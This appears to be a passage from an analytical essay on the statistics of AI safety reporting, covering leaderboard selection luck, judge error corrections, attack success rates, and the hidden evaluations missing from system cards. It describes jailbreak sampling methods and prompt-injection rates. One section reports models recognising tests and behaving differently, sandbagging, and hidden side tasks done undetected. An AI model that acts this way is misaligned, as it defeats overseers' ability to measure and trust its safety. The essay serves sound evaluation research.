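The curve is useful only if the reader knows roughly what the correlation is, and Yang and Chen show how easily an analyst can use the wrong one. They trained five variants of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on a general knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions and a mathematics benchmark with 1,319. When all the questions were pooled, the correlation between two variants was typically about 0.9. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores weights them equally, even though the smaller benchmark has much more chance error. The mathematics benchmark accounted for about 91% of the variance in the average, and the variants agreed less on it, so the correlation between their average scores was 0.46.

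That figure assumes the chance error comes from the choice of individual questions. When Yang and Chen treated the knowledge test's 57 subjects as the random sample instead, the correlation rose to 0.92.

Attack success rates raise the same issue. Separate runs of one model have independent errors when they are used to estimate the rate on Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios. When they are used to estimate the rate for coding work in general, their errors are highly correlated, because every run uses the same 40 scenarios, which may be easier or harder to attack than typical coding work. Errors for different variants of the model would probably be correlated, but less so, since each variant could be weak on different scenarios.

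The method also needs the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. A family of 26 near-copies and one very different variant has a high average correlation, but the different variant still provides another chance at a lucky score. Yang and Chen measured correlations only in public models and in models they trained themselves, so nobody outside the large developers knows what values are realistic for a system card.

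### The audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next-ranked model from a different provider. Only three passed an ordinary significance test, even before any correction for hidden variants, and the median margin was 0.17 standard errors. Many of the other rankings may still be right, but the benchmarks had too few questions to establish them.

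Yang and Chen then assumed 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, and their formula supported none of the three remaining claims. The results differed in informative ways:

- The first-ranked model had a z-score of 2.61. Its claim survived five hidden variants at this correlation but not 20. To survive 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other inputs.
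- The second-ranked model had a z-score of 3.26, but its score was so closely correlated with its rival's that the formula did not apply. The claim did pass a Bonferroni correction, which is valid for any correlation.
- The third-ranked model had a z-score of 1.81 and failed with as few as three variants.

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and nobody has shown that any provider tested that many variants for this leaderboard. The audit also suggests that a check of a safety claim should start with ordinary chance error, because if the difference between two attack success rates is within that error, there is no need to ask about hidden runs.

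### Corrections that need the losing scores

Two other methods from 2026 estimate the overstatement directly, but both need results for the candidates that lost.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) correct the top scores on public leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, which has results for 173 models on 500 software engineering tasks. They draw 268 of these tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on that sample. They then measure how much higher the sample's winner scores on it than on the full set. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and scale the average down because the full set has less chance error. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because the usual method of drawing all 500 is unreliable when models are nearly tied.

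The correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the top score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it.

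*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines automated searches for the prompt that makes a model score highest. Its method, SIREN, takes the fixed shortlist of prompts from a search and tests them on questions the search did not use. It repeatedly splits these questions in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets, and scores the prompts on the other part. In tests with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, reporting the best prompt's score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

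This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. Those weights are nearly equal (a prompt that scores five percentage points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight), so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. The best prompt may truly be better than that average, so part of the 1.0 to 3.1 point gap may not be overstatement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap combines estimation error with differences between the reporting rules.

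A developer could use either method on its own variants, since it has all their results, but an outsider with one published rate can use only Yang and Chen's curve. Xu and colleagues say that selective reporting can add biases beyond the one they correct. None of the three methods can recover an evaluation a developer left out entirely.

### Lucky selection and real improvement

Choosing the lowest rate is not always misleading, because variants of a model can differ in their true rates. The Chatbot Arena operators made this point in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They objected that the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* conflates real differences between variants with chance, and argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

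Suppose the true attack success rates of 27 variants average 10% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same as the standard error of each test. The observed rates then have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the lowest averages about 4.0%. That variant's true rate averages about 7.0%, so only half of the six-point drop from the 10% average is a real improvement, and the rest is luck.

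In general, the share of the drop that is real is t²/(t² + s²), where t is the standard deviation of the true rates. Shrinkage keeps the same fraction. If t were only one point, the lowest observed rate would average 5.3%, but the chosen variant's true rate would average 9.1%. An analyst who saw all 27 results could estimate t and shrink the lowest one correctly, but an outsider who saw only the published result couldn't.

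The real part of the drop benefits users only if the developer releases the variant whose rate it published. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. If a developer published the rate for its safest variant and released a different one, the rate would not apply to the released model, even if it were accurate for the variant tested.

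A developer can separate luck from improvement by testing the chosen variant again and publishing the new result, whatever it is. In the example with equal spread, the second result would average 7.0%. If all the variants had a true rate of 10%, it would average 10%. This works even if nobody knows the number of variants or their correlation. The second test should use new prompts, because the chosen variant may have done well partly through luck with the original ones.

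New prompts matter even more when a developer changes the model in response to the test. Yang and Chen's guarantee covers any way of choosing among a fixed set of variants, but it excludes variants created using feedback from the benchmark. Safety work often produces such variants, because developers want to fix the jailbreaks they find. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks succeed and the developer trains the model to resist those 20. The success rate on the same test might fall to 1%, while the rate for new attacks of the same kind falls only from 10% to 8%. Rerunning the original test would give about 1% again, so the result would look reliable. Adjusting for hidden variants would not correct it, however many were assumed.

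## Errors of measurement that shrinkage cannot remove

Testing a chosen variant again removes the luck from its score, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A judge that overlooks half of all successful attacks will overlook half of them in the second run too. It helps to split a published figure into three parts:

published rate = true rate + measurement bias + chance error

Measurement bias is the gap between the true rate and the average result the test would give over endless repetitions. Chance error varies from one repetition to the next and averages zero. Shrinkage reduces chance error, and false discovery rate control limits how often it is mistaken for a finding. Chance errors no longer average zero once someone has selected which results to publish, and models of selective publication account for this. None of these methods changes the measurement bias.

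As a test gets larger, its published rate converges on the true rate plus the bias. Empirical Bayes does not remove the bias either, because it estimates the prior from the same biased results. If every test in a card understates its true rate by three points, the estimated prior will be centred three points too low, and shrinkage will pull each result towards the wrong average. If the biases differ between tests, the analyst will mistake those differences for real variation in the true rates and shrink the results too little.

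Selection can also favour a biased test. Suppose a developer designs ten versions of a jailbreak test whose biases average zero, with a standard deviation of three points, and publishes the lowest result. That result will be about 4.6 points too low on average, even if each version uses a million attempts. Rerunning the chosen version with new prompts of the same kind would give the same result.

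### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires comparable estimands. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that does not show the new drug is better, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, requires each published rate to be a sound estimate of its own estimand. To check either condition, a reader needs to know which harmful requests the test represents, what the attacker may do, and what counts as success.

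One comparison of two jailbreaks is incoherent because their success rates measure different things. Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The older method got one response to each harmful request. Generation Exploitation got 392, by sampling eight responses under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising to the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore do not show which attack is better.

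Chouldechova and colleagues also found a validity problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine looks unsafe on this test. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure reached 94%. More attempts at the same prompts would only make these misleading rates more precise.

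### One attempt or many

If an attack has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on the same model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Opus 4.6 results showed that real scenarios differ too much in difficulty for readers to convert one figure into the other this way. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder's news report on a Gray Swan benchmark, gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

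| Attempts | Reported rate | Rate if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Allowing scenarios to differ in difficulty helps only partly. A beta distribution that matches the first two reported rates predicts about 85% for 100 attempts, far above the reported 63%. Many scenarios must be nearly impossible to attack successfully, and they are hard to detect in tests with only ten attempts.

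The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success on each attempt against model A in every scenario, while model B always fails in 10% of scenarios and never fails in the rest. After one attempt, the attack success rate is 5% for model A and 10% for model B, so model A looks twice as safe. After 100 attempts, model A's rate is 99% and model B's is still 10%.

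Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They also sent the 160 unmodified prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had a rate of 88%, though with a different judge. Repeated attempts can therefore account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success.

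Different developers rarely publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared how four companies reported on prompt injection in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic covered four kinds of use and gave rates for up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Meta reported results from a public benchmark with 97 tasks, and Google had published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3.

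### Errors by the judge

Even with the same prompts and number of attempts, the published rate depends on the judge. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate the judge reports will average

p = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Solving for α gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

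α = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges. The formula requires TPR to be larger than FPR. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that this means the judge must do better than guessing.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 3% of failed ones. If the true success rate is 5%, the judge will report 0.9 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or 7.35%. The reported rate is too high because there are 19 times as many failures as successes, so wrongly flagging 3% of failures adds more than missing 10% of successes removes. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.0735 − 0.03)/(0.9 − 0.03) is 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw judge scores overstate low true rates and understate high ones. For this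 judge, the two errors cancel at a true rate of 23%.

The error rates are also estimates, usually from a sample that both people and the judge have graded. If the judge in this example graded 1,000 attempts, the raw rate would have a standard error of 0.8 points. If the developer estimated TPR and FPR from 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 2.1 points, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. Running more attempts would hardly narrow that range, since most of the uncertainty comes from FPR. Having people grade 180 failures and 20 successes instead would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to find the best split between successes and failures.

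*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of AI agents that handle transactions and found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. It concludes that a judge's report of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked the judge. Zero successes in 200 independent attempts normally supports an upper limit of about 1.5%. That limit rises to 7.4% if the judge catches 20% of successes, and there is no limit if nobody knows what share it catches.

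A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For one model, the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For the other, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook an unusual safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

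Correcting both models with the same error rates can make this worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers, so TPR − FPR was close to zero, and dividing by it magnified the mismatch between the models. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but widened the interval to more than 100 points.

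Another method, prediction-powered inference, works better when the judge is poor. It takes the average human grade on a small sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average grade on all responses and its average on that sample. The fraction is smaller when the judge is less accurate, so the estimate then depends more on the human grades. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

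Raw scores from a judge can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias in favour of one model looks statistically significant.

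These corrections treat human grades as the truth, which assumes that people agree on what a successful attack is. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, count an attack as successful only if the response would work. They collected 154 responses in which models gave deliberately inaccurate answers to harmful requests instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks, and the paper's own method, which checks each step against web searches, counted 42%. They also applied their method to responses that four public benchmarks had labelled as successes, and it rejected 51%, 35%, 22% and none of them. Nobody has established whether the method or the original label was right in each case.

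The measured success rate depended heavily on the choice of judge, even on 262 responses that people had clearly labelled as jailbroken or not. The precision and recall that Wu and colleagues report imply that people counted about 45% of the responses as successes, while a judge based on StrongReject counted 53% and another, called JADES, counted 32%. For some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction, a developer may want to count any answer as a failure of the safeguards, even a useless one. The rate of answering and the rate of useful answers are different estimands, and both are legitimate.

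### The virology test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. For the o3 system card, OpenAI used a version in which each question has a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology than o1.

SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 35% in that format. Both models may have scored near the ceiling of the easier format, which would hide a real difference between them. OpenAI had also used an early version with slightly different questions, which could explain part of the change. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI did not depart from an existing standard.

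Neither shrinkage nor a larger sample would have revealed the gap between o3 and o1. Both scored 59% in the easy format, so shrinking their scores toward the average would have left them unchanged, and more questions in that format would only have made the tie look more certain. Subtracting a fixed penalty for the easy format would not have worked either, because changing the format lowered o3's score by 15 points and o1's by 24.

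The difference in formats can still mislead readers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives a score of 52% in the harder format for Beam, an open-weight model. Beam seems weaker than o3, a model from early 2025, if this score is compared with the 59% in OpenAI's card, but it is eight points ahead of o3 when both are tested in the harder format.

### Elicitation and safeguards

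Weak elicitation, such as poor prompting or missing tools, biases capability scores downwards if the estimand is the best a model can do. The average of ten results from the same weak setup is precise but still too low. Readers can't estimate the shortfall when the developer does not fully describe its elicitation, as in the cards that Reed and colleagues audited.

Safeguards can have the same effect on outside tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question in tests by the firm Vals AI. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted every refusal as a failure and one that included the answers Claude Opus 4.8 gave in Fable 5's place. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, published only blended scores, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of tasks. A blended score is a fair estimate of what a customer gets, but a poor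 measure of Fable 5's own knowledge of biology.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. Results from before show what an attacker could gain by getting around the safeguards or stealing the model, and results from after show how well the safeguards work. They gave four models chemistry questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the harmless versions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A model card that reported only accuracy on the harmless versions would make the two models look equally risky.

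Current cards mix results obtained under different safeguards. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says its tests include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, it chose section by section whether to test the version with stricter safeguards or the more permissive one, and labelled each choice. Someone who copies scores from both cards without the labels will mistake a change in safeguards for a change in the model.

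The rate also depends on how people access a model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to each conversation, than through the API, which adds none. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's attack success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios applies only when an additional protection called Auto Mode is on.

### Models that recognise tests

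A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 40% of runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 6% of the others. The measured rate of misbehavior is then 4%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there is 6%, and extra test runs will not correct the error.

Splitting the results by whether the model mentioned a test would not fully correct for the effect of suspecting one. A model can suspect a test without saying so, and scenarios that look artificial may also offer less temptation to misbehave. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 showed that such suspicion often affected the model's choices, but it did not show how much the measured rates changed as a result.

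In tests of dangerous capabilities, the worry is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. This is only partly reassuring, because the same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

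Recognizing a test may also raise a model's score, if it leads the model to a shortcut. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97% to 83.73% after identifying three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The correction links to a post about evaluation awareness on BrowseComp. Anthropic marked the three answers wrong without rerunning the questions. This may have lowered the score slightly too much, because a multi-agent version still answered eight of its 11 affected questions correctly when Anthropic reran them with the leaked answers blocked.

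### Pooling sound and unsound numbers

An analyst who shrinks a result toward the average of a collection assumes that the other results are informative about it. Suppose the true attack success rates in ten tests are all about 10%. Nine tests use a judge that misses half of all successes, and their published rates average 5%. In the tenth test, careful human graders find a rate of 10%. The average of the ten is 5.5%. If each result has a standard error of two points and the ten results have a variance of 8, shrinkage halves each result's distance from that average. The tenth result then moves from 10% to 7.75%, away from the true rate.

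Shrinkage therefore lowers the tenth result from 10% to about 7.8%, although 10% was correct. The other nine hardly change. The calculation includes no information about which measurement is sound, and it gives the adjusted rate a narrower interval than the original. If a developer graded its tests more strictly than its competitors, shrinkage would move its rate towards theirs.

A regression or hierarchical model can account for differences in format, judge, number of attempts and safeguards, and then shrink only the remaining variation. This works to the extent that the data contain the comparisons needed to estimate the effects of those differences.

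To account for test format, the analyst needs several models tested in both formats; one is not enough. On the virology test, an analyst who had both of o1's scores but only o3's score in the easier format would predict 35% for o3 in the harder format, nine points too low. The two models scored the same in the easier format, so any formula that converts one score into the other would make this error. With many models tested both ways, the analyst could estimate how much the effect of format varies and widen the intervals accordingly. These intervals would reflect the uncertainty, but they might be too wide to show whether o3 had improved.

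A statistical model can estimate each judge's effect on the grades only if different judges grade the same responses. If one company always uses a lenient judge and another always uses a strict one, the statistical model can't separate differences between the judges from differences between the companies' AI models. Even when the judges grade the same responses, it can estimate only how they differ from each other. A mistake that all the judges make looks like part of the true rate, so people must also grade a sample, and Fiedler's results suggest that they must do so for each AI model.

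To adjust for the number of attempts, the analyst needs the results for each scenario, since the average for one attempt does not determine the average for 100. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such problems are often impossible to fix afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed logs. They ran new experiments because the existing records were not enough. With a log of every attempt and response, an analyst could calculate the rate for one attempt or for many and have a different judge regrade the responses, neither of which is possible with only a single percentage from a system card.

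## Correcting one system card, and what disclosure would add

A reader who trusts every measurement in a system card must still decide what to assume about the evaluations it omits. In a hypothetical example, a developer plans 20 jailbreak evaluations of a new model, which are comparable because they use the same judge, the same number of attempts and similar attacks. The card reports 12 of them, with an average attack success rate of 4%, and the reader wants to know the average for all 20.

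### Worst-case bounds

The 12 published rates add up to 48 percentage points. If no attack would succeed in the other eight evaluations, the average over all 20 is 48/20, or 2.4%. If every attack would succeed in them, they add 800 points and the average is 848/20, or 42.4%. The overall average lies between these worst-case bounds whatever the developer's reason for leaving out the eight evaluations. The bounds hold even if the developer never ran those eight, because a model has a true success rate even on a test that nobody has run.

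The bounds are 40 points apart because 40% of the evaluations are missing. Larger tests would barely narrow the range. If each published evaluation used 200 independent attempts, the 4% would already have a standard error of only 0.4 points.

Only assumptions about the missing results can narrow the range. If the reader thinks the developer left out unflattering results, so that the missing rates average at least 4%, the range becomes 4% to 42.4%. If the reader thinks the developer only retired saturated tests, the range becomes 2.4% to 4%. A reader confident that no test of this kind would give a rate above 40% can lower the upper bound to 18.4%.

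A sensitivity analysis shows the overall average under different assumptions about the missing rates, so readers can judge which are plausible. If the missing rates average k times the published ones, the overall average is 2.4% + k × 1.6%. When k is 1, the overall average is the published 4%. When k is 3, the missing rates average 12% and the overall average is 7.2%. It reaches 10% only if the missing rates average 19%, nearly five times the published figure.

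A reader who cares about a 10% threshold can therefore ask whether eight omitted evaluations could plausibly average 19%. Outside tests of the same model would help answer this, as would older cards that contain results for the omitted tests. The spread of the published rates also helps, because if the highest of the 12 is 6%, an average of 19% for the omitted eight would require strong selection or a different kind of test.

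All of this depends on knowing that the developer planned 20 evaluations. The table shows how the answer changes with the number of planned evaluations if the 12 published rates stay fixed.

| Evaluations planned | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | Missing average that would make the overall average 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.0% | 4.0% | None missing |
| 15 | 3.2% | 23.2% | 34% |
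| 20 | 2.4% | 42.4% | 19% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 71.2% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 88.5% | 10.8% |

If the number is unknown, as it usually is to readers of real system cards, the lower bound approaches zero and the upper bound approaches 100%.

### Rosenthal's count of hidden studies

An older calculation fixes the average of the hidden results and works out how many of them it would take to overturn a conclusion. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, imagined psychologists publishing their significant studies and leaving the rest in file drawers. He asked how many hidden studies, showing no effect on average, would cancel a significant finding. The combined z-score of k studies is the sum of their z-scores divided by √k. Adding N studies with an average z-score of zero leaves the sum unchanged but increases the divisor to √(k + N). The combined result falls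 to 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, when

N = (sum of z-scores)² / 1.645² − k

Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to be a problem if N was above 5k + 10. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, cite reviews in which this was the second most common check for publication bias in psychology and ecology.

The invented card shows how misleading the count can be. Suppose each evaluation made 200 attempts and the reader wants to know whether the average rate is below 10%. A rate of 4% has a z-score of −2.83, and 12 of them add to −33.9. The formula gives a count of about 414 hidden evaluations, far above Rosenthal's threshold of 70, so the conclusion looks very secure. But eight hidden evaluations averaging 19% would bring the overall average to 10%. The count is much higher because it assumes the hidden rates average exactly 10%, whereas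 a developer that hides bad results would hide rates well above that.

*Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) makes this objection in general form: "By its very definition, the file drawer is a biased sample." In its example, researchers run 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist and publish the 50 with z-scores of at least 1.645. The 950 unpublished studies cancel those 50 completely. Their z-scores average about −0.11 because the highest ones are missing, so they add up to −103, and the published ones add up to +103. Rosenthal's formula implies that canceling the 50 would take about 3,900 hidden studies. A formula by Satish Iyengar and Joel Greenhouse, which allows for the negative average, gives about 570 as the number of hidden studies that would make the combined result insignificant.

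Fragkos and colleagues note another limitation: the count concerns only statistical significance and does not estimate the effect once the missing studies are included. Robert Orwin's variant uses effect sizes instead. Applied to the card, it gives the number of hidden evaluations that would raise the overall average to 10%. It would take 36 if they averaged 12%, eight if they averaged 19%, and three if they averaged 40%.

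### When one result is enough

A reader who wants to know how often attacks succeed across many kinds of request can sensibly estimate the average, ideally weighted by how common each kind is. The average can be the wrong target for dangerous capabilities, because one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it were bad at everything else.

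Suppose a developer runs 20 tests of different dangerous capabilities and publishes 19 of the scores, which average 4%, the highest being 9%. Whatever the missing score is, the average of all 20 must be between 3.8% and 8.8%, but the highest could be anything from 9% to 100%. If the missing score is 90%, the average is still only 8.3%, and a reader who looked only at the average would miss the result that should have stopped the release.

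Innocent omissions can do the same damage. If a developer leaves out eight of 20 tests at random, the highest score has a 40% chance of being among them. If each of the eight has an independent 5% chance of exceeding a danger threshold, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Empirical Bayes helps little with such extremes.

Legislators have also defined danger in terms of single capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act as passed, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model can contribute in any one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;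 by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Similarly, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to decide whether each identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code. A low average across risks would not be enough to meet either standard.

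### What a count of evaluations adds

Some disclosures about missing results would let readers estimate much more than others. The least demanding is for developers to report how many evaluations they ran. Reporting this number turns truncation into censoring, which changes the likelihood (the probability of the available data under a given set of assumptions).

As before, p(x) is the chance that the developer publishes a rate of x. If f(x) is the curve for all observed rates, the overall share it publishes is C = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx. If readers see n results without knowing how many are missing, the likelihood multiplies together one term for each published result:

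truncated likelihood = ∏ [p(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / C]

If they know that the developer ran N evaluations, each missing one also contributes the probability of going unpublished, 1 − C:

censored likelihood = [N! / (n! (N − n)!)] × ∏ [p(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)] × (1 − C)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

This is the truncated likelihood multiplied by the probability of publishing exactly n of N evaluations. The count therefore identifies the constant factor in p(x), which published results alone cannot do. For the invented card, the count gives a C of about 12/20, or 60%.

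That can be enough for a correction if the reader also knows how the developer chose which results to publish. Suppose the developer ran all 20 evaluations and published every rate up to 6%, and the 20 observed rates form a bell curve. Since it published 12 of the 20 results, or 60%, the 6% cutoff is about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. A published average of 4% then implies a mean of 5.4% across all 20 evaluations and an average of 7.6% for the eight missing rates. Without the total number of evaluations, the reader would have to infer all this from the spread of the 12 published rates, and the estimate would be very unstable.

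If the developer instead left out eight evaluations at random, the best estimate of the overall average is still 4%, and no one can tell from the count which case applies. Scargle thought the function that links results to publication was unknowable because so many human decisions affect it. The bell-curve assumption also makes a rate of 60% in an omitted evaluation look practically impossible, even though a developer might have omitted an evaluation because its rate was that high.

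Developers would need to say what they counted, because "twenty evaluations" could mean 20 runs, or 20 tests that the developer ran five times each before publishing the best results. A useful count would include every repeated run and every model variant.

### More informative disclosures

A list of planned evaluations, registered before testing starts, is better than a count because it shows readers which tests are missing. If all eight omitted evaluations used adaptive attacks, a reader would expect higher rates than in the published ones and could estimate those rates from other adaptive-attack results. Registration also stops a developer from shortening the list after seeing the results, or merging two tests to hide a failure. For severe dangers, readers need the list to count a missing test as one the model has not passed.

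A registered list can't cover everything. The EU code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and no one can list in advance what that will find. Developers could add such tests later with a date and a reason, so that readers could analyse them separately.

The rule for leaving results out can be even more informative. If the developer discloses that it dropped all eight evaluations because attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, the overall average must be between 2.4% and 2.8%. If it dropped them because the rates were above 15%, the average must be at least 8.4%. A precise rule also gives p(x), so analysts don't have to guess it. A vague rule, such as leaving out tests that were "no longer informative", neither narrows the range of the average nor gives p(x). Readers would also have to trust that the developer followed its rule.

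Publishing the successes and attempts for every run removes the need for a selection model. Readers could calculate the average rate, see the highest, estimate the prior and apply shrinkage, although any bias in the measurements would remain. They need both numbers to calculate a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures by AI agents, cannot be used to estimate attack success rates because public reports describe incidents but not how often the agents were exposed to similar situations.

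Results from outsiders who repeat a random sample of the evaluations are the most valuable disclosure for a reader who does not trust the developer. Suppose outsiders choose four of the eight omitted evaluations at random, run each with 200 attempts, and get rates of 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. These average 12%, so the estimated average for all 20 evaluations is 7.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 10%. This estimate requires no assumption about why the developer left the evaluations out. Outsiders could also check the developer's measurements by repeating a random sample of the published evaluations with their own judge.

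Random sampling is much less useful for finding the worst result. A random sample of four tests from eight has a 50% chance of missing the most dangerous result. For severe dangers, outsiders would need to repeat every omitted test, or those most likely to reveal a problem.

### What current practice supplies

No current reporting standard includes all of this, although some include parts of it. Under STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should state how many times they ran each reported test and, if they used only some questions from a longer test, how they chose them. For full credit, they must also state whether they set the threshold for an alarming score before or after running the test. These disclosures cover only tests that appear in the card.

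*Evaluation Cards* has a similar limitation by design. Its creators wanted to fill in their database automatically from existing sources, so they included only items likely to appear in published material and left commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the database lack at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, and the missing details make it hard to tell why.

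Outside evaluations are more informative if readers know how the evaluators were chosen and what they could examine, but reports rarely explain this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Developers' own policies may not make up for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company promised to publish summaries of its results but did not require third parties to replicate them.

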